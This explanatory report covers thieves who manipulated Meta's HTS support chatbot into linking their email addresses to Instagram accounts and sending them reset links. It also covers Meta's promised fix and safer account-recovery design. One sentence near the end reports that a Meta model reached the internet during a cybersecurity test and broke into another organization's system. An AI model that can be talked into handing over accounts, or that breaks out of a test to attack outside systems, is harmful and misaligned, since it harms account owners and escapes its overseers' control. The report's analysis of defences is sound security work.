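Even in famous cases, it is often hard to tell how a thief took an account. The Next Web reported that Meta disputed that anyone had taken the Obama White House account through the support chatbot. Meta most likely closed the original route on May 31, while some thefts continued by other means.

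### The repair Meta promised

Meta said it would fix HTS before relaunching it, so that the tool checks the email address against existing account information before starting any password reset. It was also reviewing similar recovery processes across its platforms. Meta has not published the results or said which products the review covered.

Security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Hacking Meta’s AI Chatbot* that Meta had probably blocked this tactic, but that there were many others, which "cannot be blocked as a class". He thought chatbots based on language models were not trustworthy enough for account recovery.

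His objection is strongest where the model itself decides who owns an account. It applies less to the check Meta promised, which ordinary software can make without the model. But that check covers only where the reset link is sent. In the hackers' video, the chatbot first linked a new email address to the account. If a thief could still do that, the new address would become part of the "existing account information", and a reset link sent to it would pass the check. The software therefore has to ignore any address added during the conversation, and preferably any added in the past few days.

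### Example: a correct recovery

Suppose a baker has forgotten the password to her shop's Instagram account but can still read email sent to the address on file. She opens the recovery chat and gives her username. The chatbot passes the username to the recovery software, which itself looks up the address and sends a link there. She opens the link and chooses a new password. If she uses two-factor authentication, she also enters a code from her phone.

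A thief who starts the same chat doesn't receive the link, because it goes to the baker's mailbox. If the thief asks for the link at a different address, the software compares that address with the one on file and refuses. The chatbot should not reveal the address on file.

If the baker closed that mailbox years ago, the check Meta promised would block her too, since her new address doesn't match the old one. She would have to prove ownership some other way before the software accepts the new address. The Decoder suggested a notification to a device that Meta has already verified, such as a tablet where she is still logged in. A code sent to the phone number on file would also work if she still has that number. A selfie video is weaker evidence, particularly if her account mostly has pictures of bread rather than of her. According to The CyberSec Guru, the Instagram hackers sometimes passed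 the selfie check with AI-generated videos based on the victim's public photos.

After she passes one of these checks, the service should still send a warning to every older address, phone number and logged-in device. It should then wait before sending a reset link to the new address, so the real owner has time to object.

The wait can also help a thief who already controls the account, because the warning goes to the thief, who can then object to the baker's request. The service should send the warning to the contact details that were on the account before any recent changes, and have an employee review a disputed request instead of canceling it. An employee may also be the baker's only option if she has no phone, familiar device or useful photos. The review might take days and could still end in a refusal.

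### What works in December 2026

The best recent evidence is Meta's product page for the assistant as of November 23, 2026. The page still contains much of its launch wording, including the phrase "now being rolled out", so Meta may not have updated every detail.

| Service | Status | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant for logged-in Facebook users | Available; answers questions and takes actions | Product page, November 23, 2026 |
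| Assistant for logged-in Instagram users | Available for questions; actions "coming soon" | Product page, November 23, 2026 |
| Login help for people who are logged out | Select cases in the US and Canada | Product page, November 23, 2026 |
| HTS | Disabled; no known announcement of a relaunch | Meta's letter, June 5, 2026 |

The assistant seems to have changed little for logged-in Facebook users since March. Meta still lists the same kinds of action, and there is no sign that it withdrew any of them after the thefts. These actions are less exposed to the flaw in HTS because the user has already logged in.

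Instagram users were still waiting for the same functions eight months after Meta first promised them. Meta has not explained the delay. It may have held the functions back because of the thefts, but even before it discovered the problem, it had released actions on Facebook first.

The status of login help is the least certain. Meta's page lists it as available in the same "selected cases" in the US and Canada as in March, with more countries "coming soon". If HTS was the Instagram part of that service, either Meta has brought it back without announcing it or the page is out of date. But HTS may have been a separate experiment, in which case login help could have continued without it. The page mentions neither HTS nor the thefts, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. People locked out of Instagram can't count on finding the chatbot, so the ordinary recovery pages are a better place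 to start.

### Legal and political consequences

The Daily Hodl (2026) reported in June that multiple law firms had announced they were investigating possible class actions over the thefts. Firms often make such announcements to find clients, and many never lead to a lawsuit. As of early December 2026, there is no confirmed report of a lawsuit, though one could have been filed without press coverage.

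In July, Yuan reported that Sara Isgur's separate lawsuit over stolen Facebook accounts would probably go ahead. Isgur accuses Meta of failing to help people after thieves had taken their accounts. Victims of the HTS flaw could make a more direct accusation, because Meta's own software sent the thieves the reset links.

No regulator is known to have announced an inquiry either. Meta's notices to Maine and Nebraska do not show that either state opened an investigation. In Europe, the GDPR generally requires a company to report a personal data breach to its regulator within 72 hours of learning about it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If any of the stolen accounts belonged to people in the European Union, Meta would normally have had to report the thefts to Ireland's Data Protection Commission. Meta has not said publicly whether it did.

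On August 7, US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask about a different Meta AI security incident. Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, had reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and broken into another organization's system.

### AI support for developers

Meta continued to expand AI support after the thefts. On August 4, 2026, it made the Meta AI Developer Assistant the main source of help on its support site for outside developers. It planned to make the assistant available to all outside developers by mid-September.

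The assistant draws on Meta's technical documentation and covers account setup, programming errors and Meta's compliance rules. For example, a developer can ask why an app is stuck in app review, Meta's check of an app before giving it certain kinds of access to its platforms. The assistant lists common reasons for rejection and how to fix each one.

Lieberman wrote in Meta's announcement that an earlier version for developers of business messaging services had produced "considerable increases" in the share of its users' apps approved at the first review and in the share of businesses that completed verification. In verification, Meta checks that a business is genuine.

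Meta published no figures for either increase and did not say how many developers took part or whom it compared them with. Developers who consult an assistant before applying may be more careful than those who don't, in which case more of their apps would have passed anyway. The results also come from business messaging, so they may not apply to developers with other kinds of apps. Meta also did not report how often the assistant gave wrong answers or how many developers still needed an employee's help.

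Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta makes AI Developer Assistant its primary support option*, saw the change as a step toward "fully automating" Meta's support. Meta's announcement doesn't go that far, because a "primary" route implies that others remain, though Meta did not describe them. In the announcement's examples, which involve less risk than account recovery, the assistant explains requirements and suggests fixes. Meta does not describe it as approving apps or granting permissions. A wrong answer could lead a developer to fail a review and lose some time, but it would not give a stranger control of an account.
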